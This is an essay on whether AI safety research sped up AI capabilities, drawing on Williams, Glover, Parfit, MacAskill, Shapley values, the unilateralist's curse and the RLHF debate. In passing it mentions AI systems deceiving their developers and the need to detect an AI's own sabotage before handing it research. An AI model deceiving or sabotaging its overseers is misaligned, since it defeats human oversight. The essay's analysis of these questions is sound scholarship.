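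One reader thought the world would have looked much the same without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, with progress perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025. Philosophy students already learned about thinking machines, the chess computer Deep Blue had been a major public event, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil were predicting when computers would match people. On this view, Yudkowsky's introductions between founders and investors sped up something already under way. The essay's writer replied that people too readily treat technology as predetermined, and gave the example of solar power, which was technically possible in the 1970s but which the world neglected for a couple of decades because there was little excitement or market pressure.

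Solar power is an imperfect comparison because it had to compete with cheap fossil fuel. Google, by contrast, earned money from translation and search, and had reasons to improve its language models regardless of anyone's views on superintelligence. It invented the Transformer and built an early chatbot. But the reader's guess looks low for the further step of spending millions of dollars on a very large version of that design. In estimating that rediscovering GPT-3 would take six months, Cottier removed only OpenAI's papers. In this world DeepMind, one of the most likely rediscoverers, would be missing too, as would some of the people there who wanted large language models for alignment research.

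The size of the group being assessed therefore matters more here than in the technical cases. OpenAI could have replaced almost any one of its safety-minded researchers, and Christiano put his own effect at perhaps a few days, but the movement as a whole had no obvious replacement. If the movement brought advanced AI forward by six months to a year, and a further year of preparation would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, then the acceleration raised that risk by 1 to 2 points. An acceleration of two months, the upper end of the range for RLHF research, would raise it by about 0.3 points.

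The argument resumed in 2026 over capacity building, the recruiting and training of people to work on catastrophic risks. Critics said this work had helped create the leading AI companies. One defender answered that a slower world would have faced the same dangers more blindly, without gaining enough time to make up for it. The defender also argued that AI now attracts so much money and talent that further recruits will speed it up far less than the early ones did. The second point is convincing for most recruits. A newcomer in 2026 joins an industry that already employs many people with the same skills, while Brown and Amodei joined a small field in which few people believed much larger models were worth building.

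### The cases in order of strength

The ranking below reflects how good the evidence is that safety work made capabilities arrive sooner. The delays are rough judgements.

| Case | Best evidence of a link | Likely delay without the safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety researchers in the companies | The same people did both kinds of work | Six months or more for the whole movement; days for most individuals |
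| 2. Constitutional AI | DeepSeek named the method and used it | A few months |
| 3. Induction heads | The designers of H3 and Mamba cited them as a motive | Weeks or months, for one way of saving compute |
| 4. Process supervision | Lightman worked on both the paper and o1 | Possibly none |

The first case ranks highest because its link to capabilities is so direct, although its delay is the hardest of the four to estimate. Constitutional AI ranks above induction heads because developers adopted the method itself, while the work on induction heads only suggested what to test for. Process supervision would rank higher if OpenAI disclosed that o1 depended on step-level rewards, but R1 would still show that a rival could manage without them.

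## Who is responsible when others would have done the same?

The defence that someone else would do it anyway is much older than AI safety research, and philosophers have tested it mainly on weapons work. In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Bernard Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist with poor health and small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist says that the laboratory's work will continue regardless, and that if George declines, the job will certainly go to a rival who is likely to pursue the research more zealously.

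### George's integrity and other people's plans

Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall, so they would tell George to take the job. Williams disagreed. If only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for what he lets the rival do as for what he does himself. Williams called this doctrine negative responsibility and rejected it because he believed that people have a special responsibility for their own actions. George's opposition to these weapons may be part of what his life is about, and Williams thought it absurd to ask him to drop it because a rival's plans happen to mean that doing so has the best outcome.

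Williams did not think people should always refuse. In a second example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners, and their captain offers to release nineteen if Jim, a passing visitor, shoots one. Williams supposed Jim should probably accept. He considered, among other things, how much it matters that the people at risk are real and present rather than hypothetical or in the future. By that test, a safety researcher who accepts a capability side effect now to prevent a catastrophe later is more like George than Jim.

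In both examples, it is certain what will happen if the person refuses. Williams made this condition explicit in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, and accepted that the more horrible an action is, the more probable its benefit has to be. A researcher who says a rival would have published within six months is rarely that certain.

Jonathan Glover judged actions by their consequences, but he still thought the weapons scientist's defence, that someone else would do the work anyway, often fails. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover, 1975), he points out that it would also excuse a hired killer or a guard at Bergen-Belsen, since someone will always take those jobs. He then looks for consequences that the scientist has left out. A scientist who declines the post can look for more useful research, while a rival who fails to get it may not care whether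 their next job is useful. Taking the job also makes the field a little more respectable among colleagues, and refusing it on principle has the opposite effect. Someone who takes the job meaning to do it badly has to live with constant deceit, which is hard to confine to one part of life.

The effect on colleagues may matter most for AI, because a well-known safety researcher who works on a method signals to others that it is worth their time and morally acceptable. Glover conceded that such effects won't always be decisive, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the weapons job.

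Glover also objected that people who refuse in order to keep themselves blameless may leave others to suffer the consequences. Williams answered that such a refusal is self-indulgent only when people care more about seeing themselves as principled than about what happens to anyone else. A utilitarian can have that motive too. Williams's answer defends George's character well, but it doesn't settle what he should do. As Glover remarked, we can admire people who hold a principle and still think it sometimes leads them to the wrong decision.

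### Jobs that somebody will fill

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) granted for the sake of argument that Williams was right about George, but argued that many controversial jobs are different. In his example, Sophie, a graduate, could work as an engineer for a petrochemical company and give much of her salary to charity. If she declines, the company will hire someone else, who will probably pollute at least as much and donate less. So nobody is worse off if she takes the job, and the people her donations help are better off. Her integrity need not suffer either, if she opposes such companies only because of the harm their employees usually do.

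MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. But MacAskill did not extend the argument to careers he called reprehensible, such as being a hit man or a concentration camp guard. He thought there were stronger moral objections to those careers than their consequences alone, and that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring themselves to do such work.

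Sophie's case depends on a fixed number of posts. The petrochemical company employs one engineer in that post whether or not she applies. But publishing a paper doesn't necessarily stop anyone else from publishing one, so the total amount of research may go up. Even for jobs, the effect is hard to work out. Todd (2012) pointed out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that the person who replaces Sophie leaves another post empty, which someone else then fills, and so on. An engineer who loses a place at one AI company to a safety researcher may well join its rival. 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Todd founded, later advised that people need much more detailed analysis, of the kind it had done for doctors, to be confident that an impact is low.

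A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre quotes a harsher critic who claimed more than three decades' experience on Wall Street. Asked how much everyone in the mortgage securitisation industry would have to give to charity to undo the harm they had caused, the critic answered, "More than they have ever made." The critic was comparing the whole industry's harm with its members' total earnings, whereas MacAskill compared one employee with a replacement. Both could be right, because a group can do great harm even if each member would have been easy to replace.

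### When neither of two people makes a difference

Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. The test "would it have happened without me?" implies that neither shooter made a difference, even though the victim is dead. The test fails in the same way if two teams independently find a dangerous method.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered it a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. An act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. To avoid blaming bystanders, Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. But several groups may tie for smallest. In one of his examples, saving a hundred miners takes the weight of four people on a platform, and five people stand on it. The rescue would have failed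 if any two of them had stayed away, so ten different pairs qualify.

According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), the philosopher Frank Jackson argued that consequentialists are not mistaken to ignore what people do together. Parfit came to agree, writing in a rough 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, that "the mistake was mine". A group can do worse than it could have done, but only individuals make decisions, so each person should choose the act with the best expected results, given what the others are likely to do.

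Two teams looking for the same method are rarely both certain to find it. If each has a 50% chance and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. If one team stops, that falls to 50%. Each team therefore raises the chance of discovery by 25 percentage points, so neither can claim that its work has no effect.

Parfit's later view suits a researcher deciding whether to go ahead. It is less useful for assessing a movement, because the two teams' separate effects add up to only 50 points while their joint effect is 75. A funder who can support both teams or neither has to consider the joint effect.

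### Dividing the effect with the Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Imagine that they join one at a time, and note how much the total rises when each arrives. Then average over every possible order of joining:

Shapley value = average of (total after joining − total before joining)

If two teams could each produce the whole result alone, the first to join adds all of it and the second adds nothing. Each team is first in half of the possible orders, so each gets half the credit.

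The method also works when the teams are not equally fast. Suppose that safety team A publishes a method in January and safety team B publishes it independently in July. Without either, a company would have found it two years after team A. Team A alone brings the method forward by 24 months, team B alone by 18, and both together by 24. If A joins first, it adds 24 months, and if it joins second, it adds 24 − 18 = 6. B adds 18 or nothing. So

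A's share = (24 + 6) ÷ 2 = 15 months

B's share = (18 + 0) ÷ 2 = 9 months

The shares add up to 24 months, which is how much later the method would have arrived without both teams. But it would have arrived only six months later if only A had been missing, and no later if only B had been.

But the Shapley value can hide information people need to make a decision. In each row of the next table, two teams together bring a capability forward by 12 months.

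| Situation | Delay if only A stops | Delay if only B stops | Sum of the two | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either team could do it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Each team needs the other | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| Each contributes half separately | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |

The Shapley value is six months in every row, although a team that stops would achieve nothing in the first case and prevent the whole acceleration in the second. A team that acted to maximise its own share could do serious harm. On Parfit's platform, each of the five rescuers has a Shapley value of 20 lives. Suppose one of them could instead save ten other people alone. Staying gives this person the larger share, but the ten people die unnecessarily, because the other four rescuers can save the miners without help. Parfit rejected a similar rule in the chapter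 *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, under which each participant is credited with a share of the total.

The shares also depend on who counts as a contributor. If ten interchangeable teams could each have produced the result, each gets a tenth of the blame, so a team can reduce its share by finding more rivals to include, even though the harm stays the same.

The Shapley value is therefore a poor guide for a team or a funder deciding what to do. It works better for dividing credit or blame afterwards, when people want the shares to add up to the total.

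### Why people's influences can add up to more than the whole

In the ChatGPT dispute, Christiano first complained that if many influences were as large as Habryka's $10 billion figure, they would add up to far more than the variation in AI investment. He then conceded that independent effects partly cancel, so a hundred of them would have a combined standard deviation of only $100 billion.

For independent causes, what adds up is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Each of the hundred causes accounts for

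(10 ÷ 100)² = 1%

of the variance, and the hundred together account for all of it. A cause can therefore be a tenth as large as the typical variation and still explain only a hundredth of the variance.

The correction requires the causes to be independent, but many of the influences Christiano named, such as the founding of OpenAI and the success of the Transformer, are not. The release of ChatGPT, for example, depended on the founding of OpenAI. If every pair of causes had a correlation of just 0.1, the total of a hundred $10 billion effects would have a standard deviation of about $330 billion. For that standard deviation to stay at $100 billion, each effect could be only about $3 billion. Christiano's complaint therefore still has some force after his correction.

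Influences can also add up to more than 100% when an outcome needed several things at once. If ChatGPT required both the Transformer and OpenAI, removing either removes all of ChatGPT's effect, so the two separate effects add up to twice the total, as in the table's second row. A sum above 100% therefore doesn't prove that anyone has exaggerated. A share of the variance measures how much of a forecaster's uncertainty would disappear if one cause were known, not how much a researcher should regret a paper.

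### What if every researcher reasons this way?

Conjecture called it "dangerous decision theory" for every safety researcher to excuse small accelerations. But suppose that a hundred teams each bring advanced AI forward by three days, and each correctly judges that its safety benefits are worth more than the three days lost. If the losses and benefits simply add, the combined benefits are worth more than the 300 days lost. Conjecture's objection is strongest when the teams leave something out of their calculations.

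People often treat three days as nothing. Glover illustrated this with a hundred bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they return with moral doubts. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so this time every bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go hungry again. Glover concluded that if a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each person is responsible for a hundredth of it.

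Some harms happen in full or not at all, as when a company either enters the race to build advanced AI or stays out. Suppose it will enter once it has seen twenty impressive results, and nobody knows how many it has already seen. Most papers will change nothing, but each has roughly a 1 in 20 chance of being the one that makes the company enter, so its expected harm is about a twentieth of the harm of another competitor. Parfit made the same point with nuclear engineers, who can't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if a reactor has many parts and runs every day.

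A researcher may also forget that other people respond. In what Glover called a spiral, each vote for a small party makes it look more likely to win, which attracts more votes. Similarly, each safety team that publishes a capability advance may make the next team more comfortable publishing one. The hundred teams would then cause more than 300 days of acceleration, and no team would notice the extra days by looking at its own three.

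### The unilateralist's curse

Conjecture also worries that a single team can advance capabilities without anyone else's agreement. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people could each bring something about alone, the one who does is likely to be the one who most overestimates its value.

Suppose that five teams have the same method and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one publishes is

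1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

With ten teams, the chance that at least one publishes by mistake is 89%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested that people in this position should give weight to the group's judgement, for instance by taking a vote. If the five teams followed the majority, they would publish only if at least three of them were wrong, and the chance of that is about 6%.

The copying of GPT-2 went much as the theory predicts. Connor Leahy held back his copy after talking to other researchers, but students at Brown University released theirs, and one release was enough to make a version public.

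A team that correctly judges the method harmful still has a reason to hold back, even though the curse makes publication by somebody likely and so seems to support the replaceability defence. There is a 59% chance that at least one of the other four teams will publish, so if this team holds back, the method has a 41% chance of staying private. If every team instead reasons that somebody will publish anyway, all five publish, and their reasoning raises the chance of publication from 67% to 100%.

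Conjecture adds that the errors are biased. People can gain money, prestige and the excitement of a new model by arguing for advancing capabilities, so they find such arguments faster than the counterarguments. If this bias raised each team's chance of error from 20% to 30%, the chance of publication would rise from 67% to 83%. Conjecture concludes that the case for any such work should be overwhelming. This standard seems too strict for a routine improvement that a dozen companies are already testing, but reasonable for a result that only a few teams have and that nobody could take back.

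### Races with rivals who aren't racing

In his 1988 draft, Parfit considered people who do best if they all make the same good choice, less well if they all make the same poorer one, and worst if their choices differ. Two AI companies could be in this position if the best outcome is for both to go slowly, the second-best is for both to race, and the worst is for only one to race. Each company should then do whatever it expects the other to do. If each expects the other to aim for the best outcome, both go slowly. But Parfit imagined that "some credible joker" has told everyone that the others will choose badly. Two companies that believed this would both race, and neither would have made a mistake in logic.

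In real races, bad information does the joker's work. OpenAI's staff had waited nervously for a rival's version of GPT-3 that never came.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known historical example. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled the Nazis had good reason to fear a German bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt of the danger. But in 1942, as the American project was starting, the German authorities decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb. The Allies found convincing evidence of this only in late 1944, when they captured scientists' papers in Strasbourg.

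The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project that December, after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Nearly everyone else stayed, by then for other reasons, including the war with Japan. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan three months after Germany surrendered. The original fear was reasonable on the evidence people had in 1939, but the organisation it led to carried on after the fear proved unfounded. The Soviet Union built its own bomb by 1949 with help from spies in the American project, so work begun out of a mistaken fear of Germany made it easier for another country to catch up.

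A company that suspects a rival is close can estimate what it would be worth to check. Suppose that racing cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if the rival really is close, and adds 5 points if it isn't. With a chance *p* that the rival is close, racing is worthwhile if

10*p* > 5(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/3

At *p* = 1/2, a company that races at once reduces the risk by 2.5 points on average. If it could first check how close the rival was, it would race only against a close one and would reduce the risk by 5 points, as long as checking didn't use up the lead it was trying to protect.

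## If the harms are replaceable, are the benefits replaceable too?

If someone else would soon have found the capability that a safety team discovered, someone else might soon have found the safety result too. The research would then have done little harm and little good. So if the replaceability defence excuses the side effects of safety research, it also seems to remove the reason for doing it.

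Habryka complained of an inconsistency like this in the dispute over ChatGPT. People who worked on RLHF had told him their work mattered because it might well not happen otherwise, which is hard to reconcile with the defence that others would have done it anyway. Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to do RLHF sooner or later, and that the point was to do it early. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a proposal to study such questions systematically, warns that researchers may play down the side effects of their work because they want to continue it.

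### Two bring-forward times

The objection is easier to assess if the safety result and the capability each have their own bring-forward time:

net effect = *b* × *Ts* − *c* × *Tc*

Here *b* is the benefit of having the safety result a month earlier, and *c* is the harm of having the capability a month earlier, which depends on what people would have done with an extra month without it. *Ts* and *Tc* are the number of months by which the research brings forward the safety result and the capability, respectively.

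Sometimes a single method delivers both. OpenAI's safe-completions training, for example, made answers safer and more helpful at once, so a rival who found the method would have had both results on the same day. Then *Ts* and *Tc* are the same number, *T*, and

net effect = (*b* − *c*) × *T*

Replaceability makes *T* smaller, which shrinks a paper's net effect but can't turn a harmful paper into a good one or a good paper into a harmful one. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 2, the method does 6 units of good when it arrives six months early and 1 unit when it arrives one month early. If the values are swapped, it does 6 units of harm when it arrives six months early and 1 unit when it arrives one month early.

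Replaceability can still change whether the work is worth doing. Suppose the same team could have spent its time on a project worth 4 units. The method is the better choice if the team is six months ahead of a rival, but the worse one if it is only a month ahead.

The sign can change once the two times differ. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 2 throughout:

| Safety result arrives early by | Capability arrives early by | Net effect |
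|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 18 − 12 = +6 |
| 6 months | 1 month | 18 − 2 = +16 |
| 1 month | 6 months | 3 − 12 = −9 |

The research does more good than harm whenever *Ts* ÷ *Tc* is greater than *c* ÷ *b*. With these values, it has to bring the safety result forward by more than two thirds as many months as it brings the capability forward. If getting the capability a month earlier did ten times as much harm as getting the safety result a month earlier did good, the research would have to bring the safety result forward by more than ten times as many months.

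A method that improves both capability and safety can bring them forward by different amounts of time, because a rival may find a substitute that supplies only one of them. Without it, a company that wants a helpful chatbot might settle within a month for a cruder method that makes the chatbot just as marketable but no safer. The better method then brings the capability forward by one month and the safety forward by however long the company would have been content with the crude one. Christiano argued similarly for RLHF, saying it was good to steer people away from improvised methods that gave developers no way to adjust what they were rewarding.

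The bottom row of the table could describe a team that trains an unusually capable model to study its dangers. Other researchers might have noticed the same dangers within a month of getting any such model, while the team's demonstration saves rival companies half a year. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests avoiding this by letting the rest of the field improve general capabilities and then using the resulting models for safety research.

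### Do fewer people make a safety result harder to replace?

People who think safety results are harder to replace than capabilities often start by comparing the sizes of the two fields. A 2025 count found about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety, when OpenAI alone had some 3,000 employees. The count may well be too low, since its compiler had repeatedly revised earlier years' figures upwards, but even twice as many people would be a small field.

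Suppose ten teams could find a certain safety result, a hundred could find a certain capability, and each team working alone would take 20 years on average. If the teams work independently, the average wait is two years for the safety result and 2.4 months for the capability.

This assumes that the hundred teams are all looking for the same thing. If capability researchers have ten times as many questions to work on, each question gets as many people as a safety question does, and the two waits are equal. Safety researchers also cluster in certain specialities, with interpretability and the safety of language models among the largest in the 2025 count. A fashionable question in interpretability may therefore have more people working on it than an obscure question about training efficiency.

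Counting only people who call themselves safety researchers also leaves out possible substitutes. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that universities contribute a great deal, much of it under other names. A commenter objected that alignment probably needs focused attention, which people with other aims are unlikely to give it. The objection seems right for questions that only occur to people worried about AI systems deceiving their developers. It is weaker for making models robust to unusual inputs, which plenty of academics would study anyway.

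### What companies pay for

The difference in incentives is a better reason to expect unequal times. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives three reasons why companies are likely to neglect work that reduces large-scale risks. Competition pushes them to spend on whatever puts them ahead. It is easier to see that a model has become more useful than that it has become less dangerous. And a company keeps much of the money its products earn, while the rest of the world would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

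Guest and colleagues also think it would be surprising if safety research had a large incidental effect on capabilities, because so many people are already trying to advance them. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* reports one researcher's experience that is consistent with this view. Worries about side effects had put the researcher off several ambitious capability projects, and each time someone else did the project soon afterwards.

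But those projects looked promising in advance, and such projects are the easiest to replace. A side effect can be an idea that nobody was looking for, as chain-of-thought prompting seems to have been. Guest and colleagues themselves mention a team that extended the length of text a model can handle and wrote that this "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability. The team may have overstated that influence, but the example shows that commercial demand doesn't guarantee a quick substitute.

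Companies don't neglect all safety work either. They want chatbots that follow instructions and don't embarrass them, and nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally injured a child. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines", because companies use them almost immediately to release products and build tools for their own developers. If that is right, companies have nearly as much reason to find these methods as to find new capabilities. Guest and colleagues warn that a public funder who pays for such work may only be paying for what a company would have funded anyway.

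Other safety gains may need no separate discovery. *Safetywashing* (2024) points out that many safety properties are so closely tied to general capability that a developer can train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. Bringing such a gain forward by a few months does not do much for safety, since the next generation of models would have had it anyway. Some of these properties can also be improved separately. According to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, for example, more accurate models tend to be better at detecting anomalies (inputs or behaviour unlike anything seen before), but researchers can improve detection without improving accuracy.

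So *Ts* is probably short for work customers would notice and long for work they wouldn't. Guest and colleagues suggest that the second group might include research on AI systems that don't seek more power than they need, and deliberately building small misaligned models to study how they fail. Experts disagree even about these examples, and some of the paper's reviewers objected to them.

For the safety movement as a whole, *Ts* could be many years. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, the essay that imagines a world without the movement, criticizes people who blame the movement for speeding up AI for assuming that companies would have cared about safety anyway. If companies would not have cared, and advanced AI would have arrived nearly as soon without the movement, its benefits were much harder to replace than its harms.

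### Does theoretical work have fewer substitutes?

Some safety research is so general that no company has much reason to pay for it. A theory of how several AI systems could go wrong together would apply to everyone's models, so a company that paid for it would help its rivals as much as itself. A method for stopping one company's chatbot from making racist remarks, by contrast, mainly benefits that company. Economists would expect the market to supply too little of the theory, so *Ts* should be longer.

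A long *Ts* is worth little if nobody uses the result. Suppose a theoretical result arrives ten years early but has a 5% chance of being useful. Its expected benefit is 120 × 0.05 = 6 months, the same as for a practical method that is certain to be useful and arrives six months early.

A shortage of substitutes also lengthens *Tc*. If a theory of intelligent agents turned out to contain the missing step towards advanced AI, nobody else would be a few months from finding it. Soares thinks this risk is worth taking for unusual research, partly because such breakthroughs are unlikely and partly because the researchers are less likely to publish them. Replaceability alone therefore doesn't favour theory. The case for theory depends on it being much more likely to help with safety than with capabilities.

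### Work that AI systems may soon do

Anthony DiGiovanni, who works on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale), objected to another selective use of replaceability. People had argued that s-risk research makes less difference than alignment research, because if alignment succeeds, aligned AI systems can do the s-risk research. In *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, DiGiovanni argues that the same reasoning should lower the value of alignment research. OpenAI's alignment team planned mainly to hand alignment work over to AI systems, and Anthropic's plans included this too.

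The argument relies on two premises that DiGiovanni calls plausible. The first is that companies would align models on tasks people can check regardless, because the models need this to be useful. The second is that models that only make predictions, rather than pursuing goals, could help with the harder tasks at little risk of a takeover. If both are true, AI systems will make a lot of today's alignment research obsolete.

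People have reasons to do some of the work before AIs do. They need practice to recognise good alignment research, and their work provides examples for training AIs to do it. They may learn that the problem is too hard for anyone to deploy such AIs safely. And early mistakes could carry over into each later generation of AI. DiGiovanni argues that these reasons also apply to s-risk research, conceding that alignment research is probably still more likely to make a difference but arguing that people exaggerate the gap. One reader replied that they already discounted alignment research "for exactly this reason", so at least one person applies the argument consistently.

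AI systems that can do research well limit both times in the two-time formula, which matters most for the longer one. Suppose people would need ten years to replace a safety result, but AI systems will be able to find it two years from now. Then *Ts* falls from 120 months to 24, while a capability that a rival would have found next month still has a *Tc* of one month. The advantage of neglected safety work shrinks but remains large in this example.

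The limit doesn't apply to safety results that people need before they can trust AI systems to do research. For example, people can't wait for an AI system to invent the method they need to detect its own sabotage. The discount should therefore be heaviest for safety work that can wait until after research is handed over to AI systems.

*Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* goes further and argues for deliberately speeding up the capabilities that AI systems need for safety research. This means accepting a larger *Tc* in the hope of a much larger *Ts*, and it fails if the same capabilities help companies' own research just as much. A commenter suggested first ensuring that safety researchers have enough compute and access to the best models, which would be needed in most scenarios and has fewer drawbacks.

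### Would publishing less slow safety more than capabilities?

Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, argued that safety researchers should share ideas about AI only privately with people they trust, or not at all. Far more people are trying to build superintelligence than to make it safe, so more readers of a published idea will use it to speed up AI than to make AI safe. Leake also suspected that safety researchers need other people's ideas less than capability researchers do, and thought that even a tiny push in the wrong direction is worth avoiding.

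One commenter used the difference in numbers to reach the opposite conclusion. If capability researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and are about as able, then even if every safety researcher switched to capability work, the field would speed up by less than 10%. But if safety researchers stopped publishing, all safety research could slow by, say, 50%. Christiano had made a similar point about himself in *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session. He would be a small part of the effort to advance AI even if he worked on it full-time, but he was a much larger part of the work he wanted finished before AI arrived.

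Someone replied to Christiano that if safety researchers are right about how AI will develop when most of the field is wrong, they could influence capabilities out of proportion to their numbers. The careers of Tom Brown and Dario Amodei support this. But they advanced capabilities mostly by building language models, not through the side effects of safety papers that a ban on publishing would prevent.

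A participant in another discussion put the comparison into numbers:

harm ÷ benefit = *A* × *B* × *C*

*A* is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which the participant put at 1–10%. *B* is how much they advance capabilities by accident, as a share of how much they could on purpose, at a guess 10%. *C* is the harm from a month of faster capabilities divided by the benefit from a month of faster safety research, at a guess 10. Multiplying the three puts the harm at 1–10% of the benefit. If safety researchers advanced capabilities by accident as much as they could on purpose, the harm would be 10–100% of the benefit. Critics of safety research often seem to assume ten times more than that.

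We can also use these guesses to test the case for publishing less. If safety researchers publish nothing for a year and work at half speed, they lose six months of safety progress. With *A* at its high value of 10% and *B* at 10%, their papers would have sped up capabilities by about 1%, or 0.12 months over the year. At *C* = 10, preventing that is worth 1.2 months of safety progress, so the loss is five times the gain. With *B* at 100%, the gain would be twice the loss.

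The answer also changes if withholding findings slows safety research less. If private sharing worked so well that safety researchers slowed by only 5%, they would lose 0.6 months, and publishing less would be worthwhile even with *B* at 10%. Nobody has measured this loss. Leake admitted that there was no system for private sharing. Guest and colleagues suggest restricting some dual-use findings to people working on safeguards, but warn that this makes the findings harder to check and build on.

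Another commenter doubted that most ideas are dangerous enough to hide, and argued that capability researchers come across so many ideas that they ignore nearly all of them, paying attention only to those with strong evidence that they work. On this view, withholding only the few well-tested results could keep most of the benefit of open discussion.

Several participants thought the real disagreement was about *b*. Leake believed that very little published safety research helps make AI safe. If so, *b* is close to zero, and researchers should stop doing it even if it has no side effects.

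### Was RLHF worth doing early?

Christiano's defence of RLHF fits the two-time formula well. His team did the work before it was commercially important, and he expected others to do it only later, "when it mattered".

The same method can therefore have a different *Ts* and *Tc*. Safety researchers could start learning from RLHF on language models in 2019, but it could contribute to a chatbot boom only once the underlying models were good enough, in 2022. If companies would have developed RLHF in 2022 without the early work, *Ts* is about 36 months. *Tc* is how much earlier the boom came because of that work, perhaps 15 weeks (3.5 months) or, in the more pessimistic case, a year.

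If each month of an earlier boom does 2 units of harm, the total harm is 7 units in the first case and 24 in the second. The benefit is spread over 36 months, so to outweigh the harm it would have to average about 0.19 units a month in the first case and 0.67 in the second. A month of having RLHF early would then have to be worth about a tenth as much as a month's delay of the boom in the first case, and a third as much in the second.

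Christiano argued that those months were useful because researchers could study real failures rather than speculate about them, and could find out whether learning from human judgements was affordable. He said they also gained experience in turning ideas into working systems, which more complicated safety methods would need. But most of the follow-up work did badly on GPT-3, so the early start helped less than he had hoped.

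Habryka disputes that there was any benefit. He thinks getting AI systems to do what their developers want in the short term is a different problem from making powerful AI safe, and that progress on it mostly helps people build dangerous systems faster. If *b* is zero or negative, no difference in timing can make the research worthwhile. If *b* is positive and the boom came only 15 weeks sooner, the early work probably did more good than harm. The case is much closer if the boom came a year sooner.
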